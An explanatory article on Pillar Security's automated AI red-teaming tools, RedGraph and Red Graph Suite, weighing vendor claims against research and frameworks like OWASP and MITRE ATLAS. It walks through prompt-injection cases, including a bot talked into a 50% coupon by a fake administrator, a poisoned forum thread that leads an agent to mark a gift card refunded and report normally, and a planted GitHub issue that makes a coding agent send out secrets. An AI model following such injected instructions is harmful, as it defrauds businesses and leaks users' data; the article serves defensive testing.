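# Pillar Security's automated AI red teaming: RedGraph and Red Graph Suite

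## AI red teaming and Pillar's first product, 2023 to mid-2025

Pillar Security, a company with Israeli founders, sells software that attacks its customers' AI applications, with their permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. This practice is called AI red teaming. *AI Red Teaming* (Sarig, 2024), by Dor Sarig, one of Pillar's two founders, explains that the term comes from cybersecurity, where a red team plays the adversary to test an organisation's defences. Pillar had sold simpler forms of red teaming for more than a year and a half before it launched RedGraph in December 2025. In November 2026, it announced that Vanta, a compliance-software company, would buy it.

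Most public accounts of these products come from Pillar, so independent research on attacking customer-service agents is a better source on what such a product has to do.

### Bad answers and bad actions

If the language model on an online shop's help page can only write text, the worst it can produce is a bad answer. In January 2024, a customer got the parcel company DPD's chatbot to swear and write a haiku about how useless the company was, according to SecurityWeek's *Beware*. DPD shut the chatbot down and blamed an update. A tester can look for such failures by sending prompts and reading the replies.

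The shop might then connect the model to its order database and give it tools (functions outside the model that it can call) for looking up orders, changing addresses and issuing refunds. A language model that can plan steps and call tools is an agent, and a tester can't judge an agent by its replies alone. It could send a customer's refund to a stranger and then write a polite message that looks correct. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the real risk is the gap between what an agent says and what it can do.

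*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around that gap. Its retail agent has 33 tools, a database and a written store policy. In one scenario, a simulated customer wants a refund as a new gift card sent to an outside email address, which the policy forbids without prior approval. To score the result, the researchers run the permitted actions on a fresh copy of the database and compare it with the one the agent left. The agent fails if it called a forbidden tool or if the two databases differ in anything beyond the wording of certain free-text notes. An agent that blocks the fraud but refuses the customer's legitimate fallback request also fails, so the failure rate combines successful fraud with refusals of legitimate requests.

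Attackers usually make an agent misbehave through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a model receives its owner's instructions, the customer's words and any documents it fetches as one run of text, and it can't reliably distinguish which parts carry authority. Pillar Security's *Practical AI Red Teaming*, a blog post from August 2024, gives an invented example. A customer threatens to cancel an account and the bot offers a 15% coupon. The customer asks for 50% and the bot refuses. The customer then poses as an administrator running a check, and the bot calls the coupon function with 50%. This is also a multi-turn attack, because the attacker spreads the attempt over several messages and adapts each to the previous reply.

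An attacker can inject a prompt without taking part in the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the prompt arrives in content that the agent reads, such as a web page. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) gives an example from a simulated telecom company. A user asks an agent running on GPT-5.2 to summarise a forum thread that an attacker has poisoned. The agent marks a non-refundable gift-card order as refunded and then returns an ordinary troubleshooting summary, so a tester who checked only the summary would have passed the agent.

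A shop can put guardrails around its agent, meaning filters or rules that block or limit its inputs, outputs or tool calls while it runs. One might screen incoming messages for signs of injection, and another might reject any discount above a fixed limit, whatever the model has decided. *Red Teaming for AI Agents* (Sarig, 2025) recommended fixed limits of this kind and access controls outside the model, so that a manipulated agent still cannot fetch data beyond its permissions. This is sound advice, because defences that depend on the model's judgement tend to let some attacks through. The two defences that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried lowered the failure rate by only 8% to 9% on average.

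Red-teaming results depend heavily on how hard the tester tries and how well the attack fits the application. Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM built an attacker called CRAFT from several cooperating models (*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, 2025). One model picks out the rules that apply to a request, another plans a deception, a third lists the facts to withhold, and a fourth holds the conversation. To cancel a flight that does not qualify, CRAFT might cite medical reasons and leave out the fare class. It succeeded in 70% of attempts against an airline agent running on GPT-4o. A stock jailbreak (a prompt meant to get a model past its safety limits) succeeded in 35%, less than the 42.5% for a simulated customer who simply asked. The airline test had only 20 tasks with four runs each, and the percentages are out of date because GPT-4o is an old model. The ranking still matters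 to anyone buying red teaming, since a canned list of jailbreaks can make a customer-service agent look safer than it is.

CRAFT could read the airline's full policy, which an outsider may not be able to do. Hashemi Rad and colleagues gave their attacker only the chat, with no policy, no system prompt (the owner's standing instructions to the model) and no list of tools. This is close to black-box testing, in which testers use a system's ordinary interface and have no access to its code. Averaged over six models, the attacks still raised the failure rate by 17.53% over four earlier attack methods, and putting an honest, unrelated request first in the same conversation raised it by a further 17.01%.

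A buyer also cannot infer multi-turn results from single-message ones. Cisco, which itself sells AI security products, compared 15 recent models by attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. For eight of them, the single-message and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, with the multi-turn rate higher for some models and lower for others. Against Nova 2 Lite, 34.05% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with only 7.89% of multi-turn attacks.

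### The company

Sarig and Ziv Karliner founded Pillar in October 2023, according to CTech's *Pillar Security raises $9M in Seed funding to tackle AI-specific cyber threats*. Sarig came from offensive security and Karliner from defence. In April 2025 they announced a $9 million seed round led by Shield Capital, with participation from Golden Ventures, Ground Up Ventures and several individual investors.

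Wrobel's *Israeli startup nabs funds to build defense layer* reported that Pillar had ten employees and planned to have 30 by the end of the year, and named Similarweb, Eleos Health and AvidXchange among its customers. CTech described Pillar as emerging from stealth, although the company had been blogging since January 2024. Wrobel called it Tel Aviv-based, while SiliconANGLE's *Pillar Security raises $9M to address growing AI-specific security risks* (2025) put its headquarters in Miami and its operations in Tel Aviv.

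Sarig was chief executive at the time of the funding. By August 2026 he was co-founder and chief product officer, according to *Pillar launches Red Graph Suite* (Sarig, 2026), which does not comment on the change.

### The October 2024 study

Pillar became known for its data on attacks carried out by others. On 9 October 2024, in *The State of Attacks on GenAI*, Sarig (2024) announced what he called the first comprehensive analysis of real attacks on generative AI. The analysis used telemetry, the usage records that monitoring software collects from live systems, from more than 2,000 applications. According to the press release, Pillar Security's *90% of Successful Attacks Seen in the Wild* (2024), the data covered three months.

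The headline figures were widely reported. Twenty percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded. Attacks took an average of 42 seconds and five exchanges, and 90% of the successful ones leaked sensitive data. Slashdot's *LLM Attacks Take Just 42 Seconds On Average, 20% of Jailbreaks Succeed* (2024), quoting the trade outlet SC World, added that attacks ranged from four seconds to 14 minutes.

The 90% figure needs the most careful reading, because the public summaries do not establish that customer records were stolen in nine out of ten cases. According to the abstract of Pillar Security's *The State of Attacks on GenAI*, data was exposed mainly through prompt leaking, in which a model reveals its own instructions. Those instructions can contain business secrets or even personal data, but they can also contain little more than a tone of voice and a list of forbidden topics.

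The figure for customer support has a similar problem. Security Boulevard's *Attacks on GenAI Models Can Take Seconds, Often Succeed* (2024) reported customer support as the most attacked use, with 25% of all attacks. But customer-support chatbots made up 57.6% of the applications in the sample, according to SC World's figures. If both percentages refer to the same set of applications, support chatbots topped the list because there were so many of them, and each drew on average only about a quarter as many attacks as each application of another kind.

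Sarig wrote that attacks were happening "at machine speed". Five exchanges in 42 seconds is about eight seconds each, which is also roughly how long a person needs to paste a prepared prompt and wait for the answer. Some attackers meant no harm, since one of the four motives from the study that Jackson listed in *20% of Generative AI ‘Jailbreak’ Attacks Succeed, With 90% Exposing Sensitive Data* was testing a system's weaknesses, as an ethical hacker or out of curiosity.

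Telemetry of this kind is good evidence of what people type into live applications, and laboratory benchmarks cannot supply that. The most common techniques were crude: telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, pressing it with forceful commands, and encoding a request so that filters would miss it. Telemetry is much weaker evidence for a general success rate. A monitoring company can count only the attacks it recognises in the applications it can see, and its customers may differ from other firms. Neither Sarig's post nor the press release includes the number of attempts behind the 20% or Pillar's criterion for a successful attempt. Pillar also had a commercial interest in the result, and its advice to readers included buying tailored red teaming.

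*Wild Chatbots*, by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, examined 20 chatbot plugins for websites and identified thousands of sites using ones with serious vulnerabilities. The study did not draw its sample from any vendor's customer list. It supports Pillar's broad claim that such weaknesses were common, but does not confirm the particular percentages.

Those percentages date from the period of GPT-4 and Llama 3, the most attacked commercial and open models in the study. Well-defended models have since become slower to break. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, compares two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes to break and the second more than seven hours, though the team had still broken every model it tried. IBM's *AI jailbreak* nonetheless repeats the 42 seconds and the 90%, which are best read as one company's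 data from 2024.

### What Pillar sold by July 2025

Pillar's red teaming began as a service. In March 2024 Sarig offered customers a "team of experts" who would test their systems in several stages. By August the company was advertising a "proprietary red teaming agent", a program that carried out the attacks. Pillar promised multi-turn tests suited to each application, and new tests whenever the application or its model changed.

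The fullest description of the product from mid-2025 is The Hacker News' *Pillar Security AI Security Platform*. It reads like a review and even mentions what "we saw" during a walkthrough, but its footer identifies it as a contributed piece from one of the site's "valued partners". The footer neither names the partner nor mentions payment. Pillar probably supplied the text, so the article is best treated as marketing material.

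By that account, the work started before anyone had written code. Security staff and developers described the planned application in a "workbench" and did a structured threat-modelling exercise to work out who might attack it, how and why. The software then generated attack scenarios and matched the risks to published frameworks such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS. Sarig's January 2025 guide illustrates the reasoning with an online shop that uses several agents. The tester first maps each agent's purpose, data flows and risks. The tester then tries to extract other people's data through a customer-service agent linked to internal databases, and feeds false prices to a marketing agent that reads competitors' prices from an outside supplier. Where one agent relies on another's output, the tester also tests the messages between them. The guide includes no measured results.

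Pillar then ran simulated attacks, from common injections and jailbreaks to attempts to break business rules, such as getting an agent to grant an unauthorised refund. It also tested chains of tool calls, in which steps that look harmless individually can do damage in sequence. For example, an agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email could email those records to an outsider. According to The Hacker News article, prompt-based testing cannot detect this danger. That fits the forum-thread case, where the harm lay entirely in a tool call.

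Pillar offered black-box tests for applications whose code the customer could not see, such as a chatbot bought from another company. These tests needed only a web address and login credentials. This is convenient but has a limitation that the article doesn't mention. An outside tester sees the agent's replies but not its tool calls, so if the agent replies that it has issued a refund, someone still has to check whether any money moved.

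Pillar also used the test results in its guardrails. In the funding announcement by Pillar Security (2025), Similarweb's security chief, Tomer Maman, called this link a "game-changer". Praise from a named customer is more than many vendors can show, but it appeared in Pillar's own press release and came without figures. Pillar's published figures are not always consistent. The April 2025 announcement put the company's threat data at more than 50 million interactions with AI applications, while the later Hacker News article put it at more than 10 million.

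None of these early descriptions includes the numbers a buyer would need to interpret a result, most obviously the number of attempts. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so an attack is more likely to succeed at least once if it is repeated. If one attempt at an unauthorised refund has a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). Nakash and colleagues accounted for this by reporting CRAFT's success rate against GPT-4o with one try (70%), two tries (79.2%) and three tries (83.8%). A finding that an agent "can" be made to issue refunds is hard to interpret without knowing whether it took two attempts or two thousand.

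Pillar published no error rates, so customers could not know how often the software falsely reported a breach or missed a real one. Its undated product page, *Pillar for AI Development*, advertised "risk scores" for comparing models and prompts but did not explain how the software calculated them.

The descriptions also don't specify which model did the attacking. In the IBM experiments, the choice of model affected the results, and its effect depended on the method. GPT-4o was the best attacker when it followed CRAFT's plans, while Qwen and DeepSeek models did better when they played an ordinary customer. This is a practical difficulty for a product that retests an application after every change, because a worse score after an update could result from a stronger attacker rather than a weaker application.

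## How RedGraph maps and attacks an AI agent, October 2025 to May 2026

On 8 October 2025, two months before it launched RedGraph, Pillar published *AI Red Teaming Playbook* (Lisichkin, 2025), a manual for red teaming AI agents. The manual describes how a human tester maps an agent and then attacks it, and RedGraph works in the same order.

In the playbook's introduction, Pillar Security criticized most security vendors for scoring the underlying model when, in its view, the real weaknesses appear where a model meets tools, data and business rules. Pillar's testers therefore target the whole attack surface, meaning the inputs, tools, permissions and data through which an attacker could reach a system. The company also argued that conventional security tools suit software that behaves the same way every time and can't reliably reproduce an agent's failures.

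### The playbook

In cybersecurity, a kill chain is a list of the stages of an attack, which defenders use to find points where they can stop it. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin's well-known version has seven stages. Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* cuts them to four, because a single poisoned web page or file can do the work of several:

1. Initial access: the attacker gets text, an image or audio in front of the model, either directly or through a tool.
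2. Execution: the model processes this input and starts to follow the attacker's instructions.
3. Hijacked flow: the model makes a series of tool calls that serve the attacker.
4. Impact: the calls together cause harm.

Pillar's example is a coding agent that works inside a developer's editing software. The developer asks it to open an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. An attacker has planted instructions in the issue. The agent follows them, opens a local file of passwords and keys without asking for approval, encodes the contents, and uses its web-fetching tool to send them to a domain that the attacker controls. (Pillar also labels the steps with codes from MITRE's catalogues of attack techniques.)

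Reading an issue, opening a file and fetching a web address are all ordinary work for a coding agent, so a filter that examines each call separately has little evidence of an attack. Even without recognising the planted text, the developer's company could stop the attack by requiring approval before the agent opens a file of secrets, blocking its access to such files, or letting the fetching tool contact only approved domains.

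Attacks of this kind also work on real products. In April 2026, OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reported that researchers had used text on GitHub to attack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

Pillar compares the execution stage to a buffer overflow, a flaw in which oversized input overwrites memory outside the space set aside for it. The comparison is loose because a programmer can fix a buffer overflow by checking the length of the input, but no such simple check stops prompt injection. Pillar also says most of the attacks it conducted fit the four-stage template, but does not say how many it conducted.

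To find chains like this, a tester first lists the system's parts. Pillar Security's *Agentic Entities* divides them into five kinds:

- The model, with its system prompt, its guardrails and the types of input it handles.
- The interface, including anything it displays automatically, such as images.
- The agent, with its instructions and tools, whether another agent can start it, and whether a human has to approve its actions.
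- Each tool, with its description, parameters, inputs and outputs.
- Any MCP servers. MCP is a standard way of offering a set of tools to an agent.

The tester then gives each tool up to four risk tags: it can access private data, it takes in untrusted content, it can communicate with the outside world, or it runs without human oversight. The first three come from Willison (2025). *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* warned that an attacker can steal data through an agent with all three. In the GitHub example, the issue reader takes in untrusted content, the file reader accesses private data without human oversight, and the web fetcher communicates with the outside world.

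The trifecta is a good test for data theft but a weaker one for other harms. In Pillar's earlier example, a customer talked a bot into a 50% coupon, which required neither private data nor an outside channel. Only the fourth tag would have flagged the coupon tool.

An inventory is also useful only if it is accurate. Under the heading "Proper Mapping", Pillar presents a sample inventory of GPT-5, which its testers got by asking the model to describe itself. The inventory contradicts itself by listing a human as "always" in the loop while tagging the code-running and scheduling tools as having no oversight. It also tags Gmail only as private data, although an inbox can contain untrusted content because anyone can send an email. A tester who relied on this inventory could overlook an attack that starts with an incoming message.

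Testers can still learn about an agent by questioning it systematically. SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025) presents Agent Interrogator, an open-source program by Michael Samson that asks an agent about its general abilities and then about the specific tools behind each. Samson ran it 20 times against each of three versions of a deliberately vulnerable banking agent. It reported no tools for the version that had no tools, and it found both of the basic version's tools in 19 of the 20 runs.

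The results were less consistent after Samson connected a set of Gmail tools through an MCP server. The program found the first nine tools every time, but found the tool for replying to emails in only 45% of runs. Missing that tool matters because an attacker could use a reply to send out stolen data. Samson attributed the misses to a cap of five iterations per run, so longer runs would probably find more tools but cost more.

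### From a web address to a working exploit

Pillar launched RedGraph on 10 December 2025. In *Pillar Security Unveils RedGraph*, Sarig and Karliner (2025) say a customer only has to supply a web address or a login. RedGraph then uses the agent through a browser, as an ordinary user would. They say it works with any agent people can reach on the web, including those built on Microsoft Copilot, Salesforce Agentforce, Google Agentspace and n8n.

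RedGraph next does reconnaissance, exploring the agent to learn what it does and what it connects to. The launch post gives little detail about the method, but in *Agentic Red Teaming*, a Pillar post from May, Fogel (2026) recommends watching for side effects instead of asking the agent what it can do. The tester makes a request and checks whether it changes a database record, writes a file or sends a message to another system. This guards against the kind of error in the GPT-5 inventory, since a tool that visibly changes a record exists whether or not the agent mentions it.

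RedGraph draws its findings as a graph. The nodes are the parts of the system, such as agents, roles, tools, MCP servers and datasets. The edges are the relationships between them, such as "can call", "can read", "can render" and "has permission". A small graph, adapted from an example of Fogel's, might have four edges:

- A customer-support agent can call a Slack tool, which passes difficult cases to staff.
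- The Slack tool has permission to write to an internal channel.
- A second agent can read that channel, where it looks for deployment commands.
- The second agent can call a deployment tool, which puts new software live.

Together, the two tools give an outsider a route from the customer chat to the company's live software. Each looks safe individually because the Slack tool only sends messages to colleagues and the deployment tool only acts on orders from an internal channel. But a customer could persuade the support agent to pass on a "difficult case" that reads like a deployment command, and the second agent might carry it out. To trace this route, a program has to follow the flow of information from the channel to the second agent, even though the "can read" edge points from the agent to the channel.

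Pillar Security's *RedGraph* calls such pairings "toxic combinations". They are hard to find by trial and error because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tools. The retail agent in TACT-Bench had 33 tools, which makes 528 pairs and 32,736 ordered sequences of three different tools. A graph lets a tester discard the sequences in which nothing passes from one tool to the next. It can also show how far an attacker could get after taking over one component, a feature that Pillar Security's *AI Red Teaming & Attack Surface Exposure* advertises as "blast radius assessment". Pillar says RedGraph applies graph theory but doesn't name an algorithm.

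Identifying the edges is the harder problem. Sarig and Karliner promised a map of "every connection, every permission", starting from a web address, but a complete map isn't a credible promise for a black-box test. An outside tester can confirm some connections, for instance by asking the agent to fetch a page from the tester's server and checking whether the request arrives. But the support agent's replies wouldn't reveal that a second agent reads the Slack channel. A tester would need access to Slack or the company's records, or would have to discover the connection by chance by triggering a deployment. Fogel does not explain how reconnaissance would uncover it.

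In March 2026, Pillar announced a partnership with the cloud-security company Wiz that could fill some of this gap. Sarig (2026), in *From AI Discovery to Attack Surface Mapping*, explained that Wiz's software would find the AI systems in a customer's cloud account, along with the services, identities and data connected to them. RedGraph would then test those systems on a schedule and send the results back to Wiz. It is unclear from the announcement whether RedGraph also receives Wiz's map of connections or only a list of systems to test.

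Pillar called RedGraph the world's first tool for mapping and testing the attack surface of AI agents. SANS had published Samson's mapping program seven weeks earlier, but that program does not attack what it finds, so RedGraph could at most be the first tool to both map and test.

A path on the graph might not work in practice. In the Slack example, the second agent might ignore messages from anyone except a named engineer. So RedGraph sends attacking agents to try the path over several messages, changing tactics when something blocks them. They might play a role, hide instructions in unusual characters, or start with harmless requests and escalate gradually. They also look for ordinary web weaknesses, such as a page that displays a malicious link from the agent as though it were trustworthy.

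Recent research supports using attackers that adapt. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that more capable attacking agents could still trick models that had looked robust on public tests. They concluded that current defences may need proactive, automated red teaming.

That does not justify Sarig and Karliner's claim that "if there's a way in, RedGraph will find it". Any test stops after a limited number of attempts, and RedGraph can't plan an attack through a tool that is missing from its map.

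Pillar says RedGraph validates every finding with a real exploit and gives the customer a transcript and the steps to reproduce it. This should reduce false alarms, but it doesn't reveal weaknesses that RedGraph missed.

Fogel wants a finding to include the entry point, the tool misused, the data exposed and the consequences for the business. By that standard, "the agent responded to an adversarial prompt" is useless, whereas "an attacker can read other customers' orders through the support agent" shows what is at risk. Fogel also warns about vendors who run a command inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) without escaping it, or who report an agent's normal functions as unauthorised actions. Buyers can apply the same standard to Pillar's own transcripts.

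RedGraph runs real exploits, so a successful attack on an agent in production could move money or change records. Similarweb's security chief said at the launch that the company used it on such agents. The launch post does not mention safeguards such as test accounts or spending limits, so a buyer may want to ask about them before providing a login.

### The case against testing through the API

Most red-teaming tools send their attacks through an API, an interface that lets programs exchange requests, and grade the text that comes back. Fogel argued in May 2026 that this approach misses problems with both the model's input and its output.

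The first problem is that a model may not receive a conversation as the user typed it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so developers often trim, select or summarise what they send. LangChain's *Context Engineering* (2025), on which Fogel draws, reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code summarises the whole exchange once it passes 95% of the window, and that the software company Cognition uses a specially trained model to summarise work that one agent hands to another.

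Such rewriting can weaken or strengthen an attack. A summary may ruin a multi-turn attack that depends on the exact wording of an early message. But a careless summary could also help an attacker by turning "the customer says he is an administrator" into "the customer is an administrator". A tester who sends tidy messages directly to the model would miss both effects.

The second problem is that harm can occur in places the API's reply doesn't show. Fogel uses the term "output sinks" for any place where an agent's output takes effect, such as a rendered page, a tool call or a database write. For example, a reply might contain an image address that looks harmless as plain text. But a chat page may load the image automatically, and if the address contains a customer's details, loading it sends them to whoever runs the server. Long-term memory creates a similar problem, because an attacker can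 plant an instruction in one conversation that affects a later one, and a test limited to single conversations won't catch it.

The argument about outputs is convincing, and the DTap study supports it with a poisoned forum thread that led an agent to make a harmful tool call and then give an ordinary summary. This is a reason to look beyond the reply, but a browser adds only a view of how the page renders. It doesn't show a refund tool running or a database record changing. Hashemi Rad and colleagues caught that kind of harm by comparing databases, which requires access behind the interface. A test through an API with full logs could therefore reveal more than a browser test without them.

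The argument about inputs depends on which API the tester uses. A shop's chat page typically sends each message to the shop's server through the shop's own API. If a tester sends the same request to that server, the server trims and summarises it as it would a customer's. Only a tester who goes directly to the model bypasses this processing, and Fogel does not distinguish between the two cases. Pillar's own practice is also unclear. Sarig wrote in March that RedGraph probes the "AI endpoints" that Wiz discovers, but did not say whether it uses a browser to do so.

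Fogel also sorts red-teaming tools into three generations. First-generation tools send fixed lists of prompts to a model. Second-generation tools hold adaptive conversations and ask an agent about its tools, and a few, such as PyRIT, can work through a browser. Third-generation tools map the agent's real connections, work out which paths could do the most damage, and then attack those paths. This classification comes from a vendor, and its description of the third generation matches the vendor's own product. Fogel doesn't name RedGraph in that passage, but the post ends by inviting readers to book a RedGraph assessment.

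Mapping a system before attacking it is sensible, but the generations are less distinct than Fogel suggests. IBM's CRAFT identified the relevant policy rules and planned its deception before writing a message, but it attacked only through conversation. Samson's program maps an agent but does not attack it. Pillar's GPT-5 inventory belongs in the second generation because it records only what the model disclosed. Fogel describes the step to the third generation as a change of method, not architecture, so a careful team could probably make it with existing tools.

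The classification is also hard to reconcile with Pillar's launch claims. In its December press release, Pillar Security said "current tools only test AI models in isolation". Five months later, Fogel said the better existing tools use multi-step attacks and questions about an agent's tools. His later account is more believable because he was conceding something to competitors.

### From findings to guardrails

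At the launch, Pillar presented the link to its guardrails as a main advantage of RedGraph. Sarig and Karliner told customers that findings would feed directly into the guardrails to "automatically harden" a system against the attacks RedGraph had discovered. This is attractive because a security team can often change a guardrail the same day, without waiting for an engineer to repair the application's code.

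Pillar's later posts describe a looser link between red teaming and guardrails. Sarig's announcement of the Wiz partnership covered discovery and red teaming. Sarig wrote that guardrails acting on the results could be "configured independently" for customers who wanted them. In May, Fogel acknowledged that not every finding becomes an automatic rule, and that the outcome depends on the customer's guardrails and how closely they connect to the testing.

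In Fogel's example, an attacker can trick a support agent into looking up orders with another customer's ID. The company could block the lookup tool, which would stop the leak but also prevent honest customers from checking their orders. It could require staff to approve each lookup, which would cause delays. Or it could filter out the messages that worked for the attacker, but the filter might miss other wordings and block innocent messages. Someone has to weigh these drawbacks against the number of customers affected and the sensitivity of the data. The lasting fix is for the application's code to check that an order belongs to the logged-in customer, whatever the model requests.

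Filters a company builds from past attacks are the weakest of these options. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reported that defences which recognise specific attack patterns look strong on fixed tests but fail much more often once attackers adapt to them.

A customer who adds a guardrail after a RedGraph finding therefore needs to test it with both reworded attacks and legitimate requests. Replaying the original transcript would show only that the guardrail stops that exact attack. Neither the launch post nor Fogel's article gives figures for how often Pillar's guardrails stopped reworded attacks or blocked legitimate requests.

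## How findings are mapped to OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the law

A RedGraph transcript shows what an attacker did to one agent. An auditor who has never seen that agent needs more general terms, so Pillar labels its findings with categories from published frameworks. Pillar's RedGraph product page, *AI Red Teaming & Attack Surface Exposure*, lists OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and Pillar's own SAIL. In an August 2026 post, Sarig added the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and called the whole set "the frameworks auditors ask for". Neither the page nor the post explains how the software chooses a label.

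### The frameworks

Suppose a support agent has leaked another customer's orders. OWASP's lists name the risk, and ATLAS describes how the attacker exploited it. NIST's framework and SAIL cover how a company organises its work to find and fix such problems.

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. Its 2025 Top 10 for LLM Applications lists ten risks in software built on language models: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply-chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, improper handling of outputs, excessive agency (giving a model more power than it needs), leaked system prompts, weaknesses in the databases a model searches, misinformation, and unbounded consumption of computing resources.

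In December 2025 OWASP added a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its categories are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory or context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

ATLAS is a much longer catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In both, a tactic is an attacker's aim, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as searching files for them. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics and grades techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised, by the strength of the evidence for their use. ATT&CK is larger, with 227 techniques and 479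 sub-techniques for company networks alone, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026).

In autumn 2025 MITRE added a group of techniques for attacking agents to ATLAS, developed with the security company Zenity. Fogel counts 14 and dates them to October, while MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists them under September. ATLAS has kept growing. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. A report that uses ATLAS codes should give the ATLAS version, because a better code may appear a few weeks later.

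NIST published its voluntary framework in January 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *AI Red Teaming Regulations and Standards* (Sarig, 2024) stresses the framework's emphasis on testing throughout a system's life. A red-team finding is useful evidence for "measure" but provides little for "govern", which includes deciding who is responsible for the agent. A mapping to NIST is therefore much looser than a mapping to an ATLAS code.

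SAIL stands for Secure AI Lifecycle. Fogel describes it as a loop in which red teaming, governance and guardrails feed into one another. Pillar wrote SAIL, so mapping findings to it shows only that the product fits the company's own method.

### Checking one mapping

In the playbook's GitHub example, a coding agent reads a planted issue and sends a developer's secrets to an attacker. The example is a good test of how carefully Pillar Security maps findings. Pillar assigns it five codes, two from ATLAS (beginning with AML) and three from ATT&CK.

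| Step | Pillar's code | What the code names | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the planted issue | None | | Missing: AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection |
| The agent opens a file of secrets | AML.TA0013 | Credential Access | Right aim, but a tactic; the technique is AML.T0055 |
| The agent opens a file of secrets | T1552 | Unsecured Credentials | Good |
| The agent sends the secrets out | AML.T0025 | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Correct but broad; AML.T0086 is closer |
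| The agent sends the secrets out | T1048 | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol | Good |
| Final harm | T1496 | Resource Hijacking | Poor |

The two codes for opening the file are compatible, since finding unsecured credentials is a way of stealing them. But Pillar says each tool call corresponds to a technique, and AML.TA0013 isn't one. MITRE lists the matching technique as AML.T0055 and links it to T1552. ATT&CK also has a more exact sub-technique, Credentials In Files, which covers configuration files containing passwords.

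T1048 is a reasonable label for the theft itself because Pillar's attacker smuggles the data out through DNS, the internet's address-lookup system. AML.T0025 covers any theft by traditional cyber means, so it doesn't capture the distinctive feature of this attack, that the agent's own tool carries the data. AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, describes an attacker hiding sensitive information in a tool's inputs, although MITRE's wording is about tools that write data and Pillar's example uses one that fetches web pages. MITRE created that entry on 30 September 2025, only eight days before Pillar published the playbook, so it is understandable that Pillar missed it.

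T1496 is a mistake. Resource hijacking means using a victim's computing power or storage for the attacker's purposes, typically to mine cryptocurrency, and nobody does that in Pillar's example. Perhaps Pillar meant that the agent was the hijacked resource, or had in mind what the attacker might later do with the stolen keys, but it doesn't explain. A company that sorted its findings by code might check for unexplained computing bills when it should be replacing passwords. Pillar could have ended the mapping with the theft, since MITRE's Impact tactic is about disrupting, manipulating or destroying systems and data.

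Pillar gives no code to the prompt injection, the step that makes the rest of the attack possible. This is the most surprising omission, because ATLAS has had an entry for indirect prompt injection since October 2023. The current version of ATLAS also has a code for the attacker's preparation, AML.T0099, which covers planting malicious content in a source that an agent's tools read, including source-code repositories. MITRE added that code in November 2025, after the playbook.

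In the OWASP list for LLM applications, the same attack belongs under prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. It also belongs under excessive agency, because the agent could open secrets without approval and contact any domain. In the OWASP list for agents, it belongs under goal hijacking and tool misuse. Identity and privilege abuse would also apply if the attacker logged in with the stolen keys. Unexpected code execution doesn't apply, because the attacker never makes the agent run code.

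### Coverage

With the right codes, two testers can tell that they have found the same kind of weakness even if they describe it differently. Codes also lead defenders to existing advice. For example, MITRE ATT&CK's *Unsecured Credentials* recommends watching for unusual processes that read sensitive files. Coding agents routinely read files, so a company would have to adapt this advice to tell a normal read from a suspicious one. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) found that, without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

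A mapping can also make testing look broader than it was. According to Sarig, an OWASP report links prompt injection to six of the ten categories for agents, so a vendor could run one kind of attack and claim to cover six categories. A buyer learns more from the number of different attacks run in each category than from the number of categories covered.

Labelled findings also don't show which categories went untested. If a report has no entry under poisoned memory, RedGraph may have attacked the agent's memory without success or may never have tried. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends agreeing on minimum coverage before a test and listing every category the testers left out, because "coverage gaps are findings". Pillar offers to map findings, but its product page doesn't mention a list of untested categories.

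Many failed attacks don't show that a category is free of flaws, because an attack that has failed 20 times may still succeed on a later attempt. OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends reporting how often an attack succeeds instead of a single pass or fail.

### OWASP's advice to buyers

OWASP has also published two documents that buyers can use to judge a vendor, and Fogel recommended one of them to Pillar's readers. *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* appeared in February 2026. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* explained that the criteria were needed because many buyers could not tell whether a vendor could test a real system's behaviour or only ran a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* followed on 20 October 2026. OWASP's summaries of the two documents suggest several points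 of comparison with Pillar's public material.

The vendor criteria distinguish simple systems, such as chatbots, from advanced ones with tools, MCP servers or several cooperating agents. Pillar says it tests the advanced kind, so by its own account its product is far from "jailbreak-only". Pillar gives no test results for its best multi-agent example, the route from a support chat through Slack to live software.

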